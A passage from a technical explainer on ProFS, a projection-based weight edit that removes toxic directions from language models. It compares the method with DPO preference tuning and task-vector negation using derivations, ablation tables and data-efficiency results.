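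The change to each matrix, $-PW$, has rank at most $k$, so a LoRA adapter could store it without any training. With $k = 2$ and ten edited layers, the whole GPT-2 edit consists of only 20 directions of 1,024 numbers each.

### Why subtracting the pairs isolates toxicity

Uppaal and colleagues justify the procedure with a factor model, which treats each vector as the sum of a few hidden causes plus noise. For pair $i$, they assume

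$$x_i^+ = a_i^+\mu + Bf_i + \tilde B\tilde f_i + u_i^+$$

$$x_i^- = a_i^-\mu + \tilde B\tilde f_i + u_i^-$$

The first term is the frequent-word part, which points along $\mu$ in both sentences but can differ in amount. The columns of $B$ are the $k$ toxic directions, and $f_i$ records how much of each direction the toxic sentence contains. The term $\tilde B\tilde f_i$ is the context, such as the topic, and $u$ is noise. The clean sentence has no toxic part, and the model gives both sentences exactly the same context. Subtraction therefore cancels the context:

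$$x_i^+ - x_i^- = (a_i^+-a_i^-)\mu + Bf_i + (u_i^+-u_i^-)$$

Centering removes the first term, which leaves toxicity and noise.

The numerical example follows this model without any noise. In pair 1, both sentences contain the same context, (4, −3, 0), but the toxic one adds (3, 4, 0) of toxicity and has 6 units of the frequent-word direction, compared with 4 in the non-toxic one. The first two entries of the edited column, (−0.32, 0.24), equal the context part of the original column, and the third entry equals the frequent-word part.

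Real pairs are less closely matched, and the two halves of Lee and colleagues' pairs share only an opening. In one pair that opens with national netball associations, the clean half describes a policy about investigations after a scandal. The supposedly toxic half says the associations have cancelled a tournament and contains nothing abusive. Many of the texts also stop mid-sentence, at a different word in each half. This probably adds to the noise, since the last-token vector depends heavily on what the model predicts will come next.

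Differences like these do little harm if they vary at random from pair to pair, because they count as noise and the SVD mainly captures differences that recur. Recurring differences are a more serious problem. Several of the toxic sentences read like casual commentary, while the clean ones read like an encyclopedia or a news report. The factor model has no separate term for a casual style that always accompanies toxicity, so that style would end up in $B$ with the insults, and the edit would remove both.

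Uppaal and colleagues also give a bound on how far noise can pull the estimated subspace away from the true one:

$$\|P - P_{B^*}\|_{\text{op}} \le \frac{C_k\,\|G\|_{\text{op}}}{\sigma_k\big(F(B^*)^\top\big)}$$

Here $B^*$ is the toxic part after centering, $F$ stacks the $f_i$, and $G$ stacks the centered noise. The left side is the sine of the largest angle between the two subspaces. It is 0 if they coincide and 1 if the estimate completely misses some toxic direction. The right side is a constant times the strength of the noise, divided by the strength of the weakest toxic direction in the data. A strong direction, such as one for swearwords, is therefore easy to recover, but a faint one needs many pairs or pairs with little noise.

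A rough calculation shows how the bound depends on the number of pairs, $N$. If the noise is independent and equally strong in all $D$ dimensions, standard results for random matrices make the bound proportional to $1+\sqrt{D/N}$. For GPT-2 medium, with 1,024 dimensions, this factor is 5.5 for 50 pairs, 2.4 for 500 and 2.0 for 1,000. Most of the improvement comes from the first few hundred pairs, which is consistent with ProFS needing fewer pairs than preference tuning. But Uppaal and colleagues give no value for the constant $C_k$, and nobody can measure the true toxic subspace, so the bound can't be used to certify any particular edit. The bound also holds only if the factor model is correct. If the sentences in each pair also differed consistently in style, the estimate would be partly wrong even with many pairs.

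The differences between toxic and clean vectors also appear in DPO's first gradient step, so Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of that step.

### What the directions point to

Researchers can translate a direction into words by comparing it directly with the model's stored token vectors, a technique called the logit lens. The translation is only approximate for a middle layer, because later layers transform the vector further before the model outputs a word.

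Uppaal and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 with 500 samples from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The table shows some of the top tokens at two layers.

| | Layer 14 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the clean vectors, $\mu$ | commas, "and", "the", "in" | commas, "the", "and", "in", "a" |
| Strongest direction | swearwords and sexist insults | swearwords |
| Second | "damn", "really", "kinda", "stupid" | "damn", "stupid", "goddamn", swearwords |
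| Third | "disclaimer", "Opinion", "Statement" | "genitals", "illegally", "nearby", "sexually" |
| Fourth | "nation", "globalization", "continent" | "additional", "manually", "instructions" |

The first two directions at layer 14 were labeled toxic and the next two context. A different batch of 500 samples gave much the same word lists, so the strongest directions are not specific to one sample. In the fourth direction's list, "religions" and "ideologies" replaced "nation" and "globalization".

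The label "toxic" fits the strongest direction better than the second. The second direction's words include "really" and "kinda", which aren't toxic, and the second batch added "somebody" and "messed". The second direction looks more like informal, emphatic speech that includes swearing, as one would expect if the SVD can't separate toxicity from the style that comes with it. The GPT-2 edit deletes this direction.

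At layer 16, Uppaal and colleagues label the third direction toxic too, since its top tokens include a word for sexual violence. But "nearby" and "adjoining" are also among its top tokens, so the direction seems to mix sexual content with something about location. As in *Ethos*, perpendicular directions don't have to match separate concepts.

These published lists also show only the tokens at one end of each direction. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because $v$ and $-v$ describe the same line and give the same projection matrix. The tokens at the opposite end matter as much for judging the edit, since projection stops the value matrix from writing in either direction along that line.

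### Why the mean direction has to stay

The most common tokens in English text are punctuation and short grammatical words, so a model cannot write without a direction that promotes them. Centering makes the toxic directions perpendicular to $\mu$, so projection leaves each value vector's component along $\mu$ unchanged. In the numerical example, the third entry of the column stayed at 3. Without centering, the strongest direction would have tilted toward the third axis, and the edit would have reduced that entry to about 2.6.

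In GPT-2 medium, skipping this step wrecks the model. Uppaal and colleagues ran the edit both ways with 500 pairs and averaged three runs, measuring toxicity on the "challenge" prompts and perplexity on WikiText-2:

| | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| Edit with centering | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| Edit without centering | 9.9% | 94.9 |

The uncentered model's toxicity is lower mostly because its text is broken. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", the centered model completed the familiar sentence, while the uncentered one produced "urchin" and a fragment of an invented Latin name. Another of its continuations was a string of computer code. The uncentered model also still swore, following "Holy" with the usual four-letter word, while the centered model wrote the name of a medical school.

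The uncentered edit may have removed *less* of the toxic subspace. According to a footnote in the paper, $\mu$ is the strongest singular vector of the uncentered differences. If so, the uncentered edit used one of its two deletions to remove $\mu$, leaving only one for toxicity. The evidence for the footnote is indirect. In the appendix, $\mu$ overlaps almost perfectly with the strongest direction of the toxic vectors and with that of the clean vectors, but the appendix doesn't report the same comparison for their differences.

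In its "centering" step, ProFS removes one direction from the differences between toxic and clean sentences, and it takes that direction from the clean sentences alone. The name is slightly misleading, because centering in ordinary principal component analysis means subtracting the average row from every row of the table. Doing that to the differences would remove much of the signal, since the average difference between toxic and clean sentences is a good first estimate of toxicity.

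In their explainer, Uppaal and colleagues first describe the mean as coming from the non-toxic examples, but then define $\mu$ as the mean of the table of differences. Implementing the second version would protect the average toxic shift from the edit, which was meant to delete it. The definition in the paper is the one that makes sense.

Even the correct version of centering leaves a little toxicity in the weights, because it removes from the estimate any part of a toxic direction that overlaps with $\mu$. This seems a reasonable tradeoff, given how much damage the alternative does. Centering also protects only the most frequent words. Slang, particular topics and the names of social groups can still enter the subspace if they are more common in the toxic halves of the pairs.

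### How many directions to delete

If $k$ is too small, toxic directions remain, and if it is too large, the edit starts deleting context. The traditional way to choose $k$ is to plot the singular values from largest to smallest and look for the "elbow" where the curve flattens. Uppaal and colleagues reject this as subjective and unreliable in high dimensions, and instead use ScreeNot, a statistical method that estimates how many singular values to keep to recover a simple pattern from noisy data.

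Uppaal and colleagues ran ScreeNot separately on each layer, with 50 pairs and a maximum of 10 directions. It most often returned 2 or 3, and occasionally 4 or 5. ScreeNot looks for the best overall approximation of the table and has no information about which directions are toxic, so they used its answers as a range to search. They then chose the final value by cross-validation, which means trying several values on held-out data. This gave $k$ = 2 for GPT-2 and $k$ = 10 for all the larger models.

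The value of 10 equals the maximum allowed for ScreeNot. If the cross-validation had the same limit, the best value for the larger models could be higher. We also can't rule out a lower value, because the paper has no table of toxicity and perplexity at different values of $k$. The two choices are a similar share of the internal space, at 2 of 1,024 dimensions in GPT-2 medium and 10 of 4,096 in Mistral 7B, or roughly 0.2% in each.

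Removing a small share of the dimensions doesn't guarantee a small effect. Deleting two directions in ten layers of GPT-2 medium raised perplexity by 2.8 points, or about 9%. In the larger models, some of the ten directions probably represent context, since the third direction at layer 14 of GPT-2 already did. Uppaal and colleagues list sensitivity to the choice of directions among the method's main limitations, and warn that a poor choice can drastically damage a model's abilities.

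The paper and the explainer also describe the selection differently. The paper's algorithm automatically selects the top $k$ directions, while the explainer's method selects those that look toxic under the logit lens. For GPT-2 at layer 14, both rules select the same two directions. At layer 16, a person reading the tokens might select three, but the algorithm with $k$ = 2 removes only two and leaves the direction that promotes sexual violence. Reading the tokens could make the edit more precise, since the user could also skip a direction that looks like harmless slang. But someone would have to judge the directions at every edited layer instead of applying a fixed rule.

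### Which layers to edit

Uppaal and colleagues choose $L_0$ somewhere in the middle of the model, because earlier research found that lower layers process shallow features of text and higher ones process meaning. They tested this choice on GPT-2 medium by editing different ranges:

| Layers edited | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| 1–10 | 74.6% | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 44.8% | 30.1 |
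| 10–20 | 32.0% | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| 1–24 | 49.8% | 46.3 |

The reduction in toxicity clearly depends on the higher layers. Editing layers 15–24 raised perplexity by 2.8 points, whereas editing layers 10–20 raised it by 0.7 and still achieved about three quarters of the reduction in toxicity. The claim that editing the higher layers also preserves ability best is therefore only partly right, and a developer who cared more about fluency could reasonably choose layers 10–20.

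Surprisingly, the same edit in layers 1–10 raised the model's toxicity by 27 points. The three runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points, but the rise is too large to dismiss. Lower layers handle basic features of language, which would explain a loss of fluency but not a rise in toxicity.

One possible explanation is that early vectors mostly represent individual words. The strongest differences there would then reflect which words the sentences contain more than whether the sentences are abusive, and deleting them would pass unfamiliar vectors to every later layer. Another is that some early blocks normally push the running representation away from insults. Projection would delete that push too, because it removes both the positive and negative components along a direction. Checking which tokens the early directions correspond to, or removing only the positive or only the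 negative components, would help distinguish these explanations.

Editing all 24 layers barely changed toxicity, apparently because two effects cancelled out. Editing only layers 1–10 raised it by 26.6 percentage points, while editing only layers 15–24 lowered it by 21.2. Adding both changes to the original 48.0% predicts about 53%, reasonably close to the observed 49.8%. Uppaal and colleagues found a similar pattern for individual tokens. The changes in a token's probability from editing layers 11–24 one at a time added up to nearly the change from editing them all together.

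The paper gives two different starting layers for the edits to each model. In the main text, edits start at layer 11 for GPT-2 and GPT-J, and at layer 15 for the other models. The appendix lists layers 15–24 for GPT-2, 10–28 for GPT-J and 20–32 for the rest. The appendix is probably right for GPT-2, because the main result of 26.8% toxicity and 32.5 perplexity exactly matches the layer test's result for layers 15–24. The other models' settings can't be checked this way, so anyone reproducing those results would have to try both. The difference could matter, since moving the range by five layers changed GPT-2's toxicity by 5 points and its perplexity by 2.

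### What the edit cannot reach

ProFS filters only some of the additions to the running representation. In GPT-2 medium, the edit covers the MLP value matrices of 10 layers out of 24. The following can all still write along the directions it removed:

- the vectors that represent the tokens of the prompt, which start the running sum
- attention in every layer
- the feed-forward blocks in layers 1–14
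- the constant vector that each of GPT-2's feed-forward blocks adds to its output, if the user follows the published formula, which changes only the matrix

Suppose the final representation has a component of 6 along a toxic direction, made up of 1 from the prompt's tokens, 2 from attention, 1 from the lower feed-forward blocks and 2 from the upper ones. Even a perfectly estimated edit would directly remove only the 2 from the upper feed-forward blocks. It would also have some indirect effect, because later layers would receive a less toxic input and might add less toxicity, but the model would still favour the insult.

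The edit doesn't fully stop the upper blocks from writing along a removed direction either. ProFS calculates a separate subspace for each layer, so layer 15 can no longer write along its own toxic directions, but layer 16 still can, except where the two layers' subspaces overlap. The similar token lists at layers 14 and 16 suggest that neighbouring subspaces overlap a lot. A later variant of the method uses a single subspace for all layers.

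The most important gap in ProFS is probably attention, which Uppaal and colleagues leave to future work. They compared ProFS with a method that steers the outputs of attention heads during generation without changing the weights. On GPT-2 medium, that method lowered toxicity to 27.9%, almost the same as ProFS at 26.8%. Zhang and colleagues' negated LoRA also lowered toxicity by changing only attention. Both results suggest that much of a model's toxic output depends on attention, and that editing both attention and the feed-forward blocks might lower toxicity more than editing either alone.

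The test prompts probably make this gap more visible. The "challenge" prompts often contain abuse, which attention can carry forward to the position where the model predicts the next word. After the edit, toxicity on these prompts is still more than half its original level. Some of what remains may come through the input and attention, and some from toxic directions that weren't among the top two or that the SVD estimated badly. Projecting the attention outputs as well would show how much each contributes.

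The edit also leaves the first matrix of each feed-forward block unchanged. Its keys can still detect a toxic pattern that reaches them and trigger the same value vectors, but those vectors have lost their component in the toxic subspace. This is gentler than deleting the most toxic value vectors, since each vector keeps everything it contributes outside that subspace.

### How projection differs from negation

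Unlike negation, ProFS has no λ to tune. Its formula is a special case of a more general one,

$$W_{\text{edited}} = (I-\alpha P)\,W$$

with $\alpha$ fixed at 1. A value of 0.5 would halve the toxic component of every column, and a value of 2 would reverse it, turning a column that promotes insults into one that suppresses them equally strongly. Fixing $\alpha$ at 1 rules out this kind of overshoot. It also takes away the simplest way to soften an edit that does too much damage. The user can only delete fewer directions or edit fewer layers, and both are coarse adjustments.

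The two methods also treat the opposite end of a toxic direction differently. Negation pushes the model one way, while projection also erases the components of value vectors that discourage insults. If a vector that discourages insults always fired together with an equally strong one that promotes them, their effects already cancelled out, so erasing both changes nothing. But if it fires mainly in formal or polite contexts, the edited model loses some of its restraint there. On prompts that provoke abuse, toxicity fell from 48.0% to 26.8%, so removing the toxic ends had a larger overall effect than removing the opposite ends. Testing on those prompts can't show whether toxicity rose slightly on ordinary ones.

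Projection removes both ends of a direction, so it works without identifying which end is toxic. For the same reason, swapping the toxic and clean labels in some pairs has almost no effect on the result.

Projection may have an advantage over negation on models that are already very toxic, where negation may have only a weak task vector to subtract. Projection removes the component that the value matrices already have along the toxic directions, so the larger that component is, the more the weights change.

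Projection is also harder to undo than negation. Anyone with the task vector can restore a negated model's original weights exactly by adding λ times the vector back. Knowing the toxic directions isn't enough to reverse a projection, because many different matrices become identical once those directions are removed. In the numerical example, the columns (1, 2, 3) and (0.4, 1.2, 3) both become (−0.32, 0.24, 3). Restoring the matrix would also require a record of each column's component along each direction. This gives an open-weight model very little protection, since anyone can download the unedited version, and further training on toxic text could make the edited model write along those directions again.

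## How much data does projection need compared with preference tuning?

On GPT-2 medium, ProFS needs about 50 preference pairs to clearly lower toxicity, and using more than 500 adds almost no benefit. In the same experiment, DPO had little effect with fewer than 500 pairs. But when other researchers trained DPO on thousands of pairs, it reduced toxicity by a larger share than ProFS did.

### Results by sample size

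Uppaal and colleagues gave both methods the same numbers of pairs from Lee and colleagues' dataset, and ran each sample size three times with different random samples. They measured toxicity on the "challenge" prompts, where the original model scores 48.0%, and perplexity on WikiText-2, where its perplexity is 29.7. The ± figures are standard deviations across the three runs.

| Pairs | ProFS toxicity | ProFS perplexity | DPO toxicity | DPO perplexity |
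|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.7% ± 4.1 | 31.2 | 47.9% ± 4.2 | 29.7 |
| 10 | 42.6% ± 6.8 | 31.2 | 47.7% ± 4.1 | 29.7 |
| 20 | 38.7% ± 4.7 | 32.0 | 47.5% ± 4.0 | 29.7 |
| 50 | 30.6% ± 3.5 | 31.4 | 47.4% ± 3.3 | 29.8 |
| 100 | 28.6% ± 3.3 | 32.4 | 46.1% ± 2.7 | 29.7 |
| 500 | 26.8% ± 0.9 | 32.5 | 37.6% ± 1.0 | 29.8 |
| 1,000 | 26.6% ± 0.7 | 32.3 | 37.6% ± 0.5 | 29.8 |

With 50 pairs, ProFS achieved about four fifths of the toxicity reduction it achieved with 1,000. The table doesn't show DPO achieving similar results with any number of pairs, though Uppaal and colleagues say it needs orders of magnitude more data to do so. DPO's toxicity was the same at 500 and 1,000 pairs, and it was still 36.4% in a separate run with 2,000. This suggests that something other than the number of pairs limited DPO.

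They also say that ProFS can reduce toxicity with as few as five pairs. Average toxicity fell, but the runs varied so much that none of the reductions at 5, 10 or 20 pairs is statistically clear, and ten pairs did worse than five. Fifty is the smallest number of pairs for which the evidence is convincing. In a separate check that supports this, the toxic subspace from 50 pairs overlapped very strongly with one from 500, while a random matrix had almost no overlap.

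These counts exclude the data needed to choose the settings. The number of directions, $k$, came from cross-validation, and the choice of layers matters a great deal, so a developer with only 50 pairs for a new model would still need some way to test the result. The counts also exclude the validation pairs that DPO needs for deciding when to stop training.

ProFS's lower toxicity comes with higher perplexity, which rises by 2.8 points at 500 pairs, compared with 0.1 for DPO. More than half of ProFS's increase is already present at five pairs, presumably because deleting any two strong directions from ten layers does some damage, however well they match toxicity. The two edited models seem to write about equally fluent text. When a larger model, GPT-2 XL, scored their output, perplexity was 19.0 for both, compared with 18.5 for the original model.

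A fairer comparison would match the two methods on perplexity, and the layer test comes close. When ProFS edited layers 10–20 instead of 15–24, toxicity was 32.0%, well below DPO's 37.6%, and perplexity was 30.4, 0.6 points above DPO's. So ProFS's higher perplexity doesn't fully explain its lead over this version of DPO.

ProFS is also faster. With 500 pairs on one graphics card, it took 16 seconds, compared with 187 for DPO. ProFS processes each text once, while DPO repeatedly computes gradients and updates the model. Memory use on the card was similar, at 9.6 and 10.0 gigabytes, but ProFS used about twice as much ordinary system memory. For a model this small, the three-minute difference hardly matters unless a developer plans to repeat the edit many times.

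### Larger models

Uppaal and colleagues also compared the methods on four models with six to seven billion parameters: Mistral 7B, a version of Mistral fine-tuned on conversations, OPT-6.7B and GPT-J. They report that ProFS with 500 pairs almost always reduced toxicity more than DPO with 2,000.

General ability changed little with either method. After ProFS, the average score on the seven zero-shot tasks rose slightly for OPT (51.6 to 51.8) and GPT-J (51.9 to 52.5), and fell slightly for the fine-tuned Mistral (63.6 to 63.2). For the original Mistral, the paper's summary table shows a fall from 64.2 to 63.6, but the individual task scores average 63.2. For DPO, the table shows 65.3, but the task scores average 64.6. By the task averages, ProFS therefore lowered the original Mistral's score by about one point. The largest drop on a single task was three points, on WinoGrande, a test of common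 sense.

The comparison shows that ProFS with 500 pairs can outperform DPO with 2,000 under one set of training choices. It doesn't show how many pairs DPO would need to match ProFS on these models, because it tests each method with only one amount of data.

### Why an SVD might need fewer pairs

The theoretical argument compares ProFS with the first step of DPO. Uppaal and colleagues simplify the model to a single weight matrix $W$ that turns an internal vector $x$ into a prediction, where each possible next word has its own output vector $w$. With + marking the toxic text and − the clean one, pair $i$ then contributes the following to the gradient, up to a constant:

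$$w_i^+(x_i^+)^\top - w_i^-(x_i^-)^\top$$

DPO averages these contributions over all the pairs and moves the weights against the result. Substituting the factor model from the previous section splits each contribution into four parts:

$$(a_i^+w_i^+ - a_i^-w_i^-)\mu^\top + w_i^+f_i^\top B^\top + (w_i^+-w_i^-)\tilde f_i^\top\tilde B^\top + \text{noise}$$

Only the second part concerns toxicity. The third is the context, which the two texts are supposed to share. It doesn't cancel, because each text's next word multiplies it by a different vector. DPO therefore has to average the context away over many pairs on different topics. Random errors in an average shrink with the square root of the sample size, so going from 50 pairs to 500 makes them only about three times smaller.

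ProFS removes the context and $\mu$ components before estimating the toxic directions, then keeps only the top $k$ directions, which discards most of the remaining noise.

The explanation is less convincing about the SVD's role. If there were only one toxic direction, every pair contained the same amount of it, and the noise were purely random, the plain average of the difference vectors would estimate that direction better than an SVD, because averaging uses the fact that all the differences point the same way. An SVD has the advantage when the amounts vary. For example, if half the toxic texts lie at one end of a second direction and half at the other, that direction cancels out in the average, but the SVD can still find it. A simple baseline that projects out the average centered difference would show how much the SVD adds.

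The theory also covers only which direction to move the weights in, not how far. ProFS removes its directions completely, even when they are estimated from only five pairs. DPO moves the weights a little at each step, and one pass over 50 pairs in batches of four takes 13 steps. DPO could have learned the right direction from 50 pairs and still barely moved the weights along it. Training on the same 50 pairs for as many steps as DPO normally takes on several thousand would show whether the problem was too few pairs or too few steps.

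### How strong was the DPO baseline?

Uppaal and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' code and default settings, with a learning rate of one millionth and early stopping after ten checks without improvement in validation loss. When Lee and colleagues trained with these settings, the validation loss converged after about 6,000 pairs, three times as many as in the largest DPO run in the ProFS paper.

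Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, trained DPO on all 24,576 pairs of the same dataset, with a learning rate ten times higher, up to five passes and an early-stopping patience of 30 checks. They also added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The table compares the GPT-2 medium results, and its last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

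| | Pairs | Toxicity before and after | Reduction | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFS | 500 | 48.0%, 26.8% | 44% | 9% |
| DPO, Uppaal and colleagues | 2,000 | 48.0%, 36.4% | 24% | 1% |
| DPO, Lee and colleagues | about 6,000 | 45.3%, 20.8% | 54% | 8% |
| DPO, Yang and colleagues | 24,576 | 54.5%, 21.0% | 61% | 7% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because Lee and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective and the others used Detoxify. Even the two Detoxify baselines differ by 6.5 points, so the teams must have generated or scored the text differently. Still, both well-trained versions of DPO reduced toxicity by a larger percentage than ProFS, with a similar increase in perplexity. ProFS therefore looks like the better choice for a developer with a few hundred pairs, but one who already has thousands may get more from DPO.

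No one has shown how DPO performs on 500 pairs with the stronger settings. Yang and colleagues changed the amount of data and the training settings together, so either could account for the improvement.

The baseline may be even weaker for the larger models, where Uppaal and colleagues trained a rank-64 LoRA instead of all the weights. Adapters generally need a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained their GPT-2 adapters at 0.0005. If Uppaal and colleagues kept the default learning rate for Mistral, it was 500 times lower than Zhang's, and the adapter may have learned very little. DPO can work well on Mistral 7B. Yang and colleagues used it to lower the model's toxicity score from 0.507 to either 0.191 or 0.221 (their two tables disagree).

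All of these comparisons also rely on one synthetic dataset, which may suit projection unusually well. PPLM generated the toxic half of each pair by steering GPT-2 medium toward text that a single linear classifier, applied to the same model's internal vectors, would label toxic. A method that finds a few linear directions in GPT-2 medium should do well on these pairs. Pairs that people wrote or collected might differ in more varied ways, and ProFS might then need more of them.

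The pairs were also easy to produce only because people had already labelled the about 560,000 comments used to train PPLM's classifier. Projection and preference tuning both benefited from those labels.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

Annotators often disagree about what is toxic, so some pairs in a real dataset will have their labels the wrong way round. Uppaal and colleagues simulated this by swapping the toxic and clean labels in a growing share of 500 pairs:

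| Pairs with swapped labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFS toxicity | 26.8% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 28.2% |
| DPO toxicity | 37.6% | 42.1% | 44.6% | 45.8% | 48.0% | 51.4% |

Swapping half the labels leaves them with no information. ProFS still works almost as well as it does with the original labels, but DPO makes the model more toxic.

DPO also loses more of its effect than it would if each swapped pair only cancelled one correct pair. With 10% of the pairs swapped, cancellation alone would reduce the effect by about 20%, but the actual reduction was 43%. One possible reason is that the clean continuation in each pair is GPT-2's own most likely one, so training can't make it much likelier, whereas the toxic continuation starts out unlikely and can become much more likely. A swapped pair might therefore increase toxicity more than a correct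 pair reduces it.

ProFS's result follows from the algebra. Swapping the labels of pair $i$ turns its difference vector $t_i$ into $-t_i$. The SVD's directions depend only on the matrix

$$T^\top T = \sum_i t_i t_i^\top$$

and since $(-t_i)(-t_i)^\top = t_i t_i^\top$, swapping any number of pairs leaves that sum unchanged.

In the example from the previous section, the centered differences were (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0). Reversing the second gives (−6, −8, 0), which lies on the same line, so the SVD still returns (0.6, 0.8, 0). But the average difference changes from (4.5, 6, 0) to (−1.5, −2, 0), which is shorter and points the opposite way. A method that averages the differences, as DPO's first step does, would now push the model toward toxicity.

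The labels affect ProFS only through $\mu$, the average of the supposedly clean vectors. Swapping labels mixes some toxic vectors into that average. In GPT-2 medium, the averages of the toxic and clean vectors point in almost the same direction at every layer, so $\mu$ hardly changes. This is probably much of the reason the ProFS row changes so little, although the 1.3-point rise is also within the variation between runs.

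The test covers only one kind of bad data, pairs with swapped labels. ProFS tolerates these because each pair still contrasts a toxic text with a clean one. If both texts were harmless, or if they differed mainly in topic, the difference vector would point in another direction and could change the subspace.

Uppaal and colleagues also tested two other detoxification methods with corrupted inputs. DExperts, which combines the predictions of a toxic and a non-toxic model during generation, had the lowest toxicity of any method, 13.9%, though its text was less fluent. Swapping its two models raised toxicity to 88%. Swapping the positive and negative prompts in Toxification Reversal, the attention-steering method from the previous section, raised toxicity from 27.9% to 54.9%. These complete reversals are a harsher test than swapping half the labels, but ProFS would also pass it, because a complete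 reversal would change only which sentences $\mu$ comes from.

### Can ProFS learn a preference?

The drawback of this robustness is that ProFS uses the information about which text in a pair someone preferred only to estimate $\mu$. Someone who marked the toxic texts as preferred to make a model more abusive would get nearly the same edit, and the model would become less abusive. The pairs determine which directions ProFS deletes, but the effect of deleting them depends on how the model already used them. On prompts that provoke abuse, GPT-2 used them mostly to write insults, so deleting them reduced toxicity.

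That makes another of the paper's results harder to interpret. Uppaal and colleagues applied ProFS and DPO to Mistral 7B using 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a dataset in which the preferred answer to each prompt comes from GPT-4. GPT-4o mini then compared each modified model's answers with the original model's for helpfulness, harmlessness and detail. The ProFS model won 78.2% of its comparisons and the DPO model won 74.1%. They present this as evidence that ProFS can align a model with a broad range of preferences using little data.

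ProFS's lead over DPO is modest, and a gap of 4.1 points could easily be chance if the test had, say, 500 prompts. Because ProFS ignores the sign of each difference, it should produce almost the same edit, and so almost the same win rate, from a dataset that labelled GPT-4's answers as the *bad* ones. The 78.2% win rate is therefore not evidence that Mistral learned to prefer answers like GPT-4's.

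One possible explanation is that the original Mistral 7B wasn't trained as an assistant. GPT-4's answers probably differ from the rejected ones in tone and structure as well as in quality, and Mistral's own answers may mostly resemble the rejected ones. Projecting out those differences could then help, even though the edit contains no information about which kind of answer is better. On a model that was already a good assistant, the same edit might make the answers worse.

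The judge, GPT-4, may also be rewarding something simpler. In one example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without permission. The original model warns against it and then starts to list the steps, while the edited model says twice that you can't do it. In another, the user wants to build a fake banking website. The original model wrongly says that encryption makes this impossible, while the edited model rambles, saying that you can't, that you could try, and that you would probably succeed and then get caught. GPT-4 preferred the edited model's answer both times, which is reasonable in the first example but odd in the second.

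Uppaal and colleagues checked the judge against the dataset's labels, and its choices matched 93.2% of the time. But GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in that check, and a judge from the same family of models may have picked them out by their style.

A further test used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that sorts its examples by type of harm. The edited Mistral's win rate over the original averaged 74% across 19 categories, ranging from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity. Every category's win rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 prompts per category. With so few prompts, chance could explain the 56% but not the 88%.

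Two controls would settle most of this. The first would run ProFS on HH-Golden with every label reversed. If the algebra is right, the win rate should be nearly the same. The second would delete ten directions unrelated to the preference pairs. If that edit also won far more than half of the comparisons, the judge would be favoring a side effect of editing rather than anything in the preference data.

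### The data that negation uses

Negation needs toxic texts, but they don't have to be paired with non-toxic ones. Zhang et al. and Gao et al. trained each anti-expert on roughly 23,000 to 32,000 toxic texts.

These numbers are far larger than 500 pairs, but they show how much data the researchers chose to train on, not how much negation needs. A LoRA can often pick up a strong style from much less text, and it would be easy to plot toxicity against the number of comments used to train the anti-expert. Toxic comments are also easier to obtain than matched pairs. Civil Comments already contains many thousands of rated examples, whereas for each pair a person or another model has to write two versions of the same passage.

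Wrong labels would also affect negation differently from ProFS. A civil comment in the toxic training set adds more ordinary language to the task vector, and subtracting that vector removes some of that language from the model. If the anti-expert were trained on civil comments by mistake, subtraction would move the model away from civil writing, a failure with no equivalent in ProFS.

### Later comparisons

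Later evidence on sample size mostly repeats the original design. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) and its revision, *Projecting Out the Malice*, report that both ProFS and their own projection method beat DPO with fewer pairs. The first version used the same sample sizes as the original design, 500 pairs for projection and 2,000 for DPO. The replication is useful, but it doesn't show how DPO improves with more data.

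The revised paper gives a reason to doubt that 500 pairs are enough at every layer. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small recent model, the strongest direction from 500 pairs promoted swearwords at layers 21 and 22, but at layer 27 it promoted words such as "Conference" and "Broadcasting". The paper's explanation is that some layers represent toxicity only weakly, so noise from a limited sample can obscure it. ProFS edits every layer from its starting layer to the last, so at a layer like 27 it would remove something other than toxicity.

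Yang and colleagues reduced the data much further. They took the stored token vectors of five swearwords and insults, subtracted the average vector of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome", and used the result to decide which neurons to turn slightly up or down while the model writes. At a moderate setting, this lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.238, close to the 0.210 they got from DPO with 24,576 pairs. Perplexity didn't change, but the overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones fell from 0.193 to 0.178. The method changes activations, not weights, so it must be applied every time the model runs. But it suggests that finding a rough toxic direction takes very little data, and a weight projection built from the same ten words would be a natural baseline for ProFS.

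## Does projection change the model in the same way as preference tuning?

ProFS and DPO both make toxic words less likely, but ProFS deletes directions through which a layer's value matrix can promote toxic words, while DPO leaves those directions in the weights and changes how strongly the model uses them. Uppaal and colleagues nonetheless describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step, and support this with a derivation and two experiments on GPT-2 medium.

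### The first DPO step in a simplified model

The derivation uses the one-matrix model from the previous section, with weights $W$, an internal vector $x$ and an output vector $w_y$ for each token $y$:

$$\pi_W(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_y^\top W x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. As before, + marks the toxic text and − the clean text. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before training. The DPO loss that prefers the clean text is then

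$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_W(y^-\mid x^-)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x^-)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_W(y^+\mid x^+)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x^+)}\right)\right]$$

Before the first step, the model in training is identical to the original, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. The slope of $-\log\sigma$ at 0 is −1/2, which gives

$$\nabla_W L = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_W\log\pi_W(y^+\mid x^+) - \nabla_W\log\pi_W(y^-\mid x^-)\right]$$

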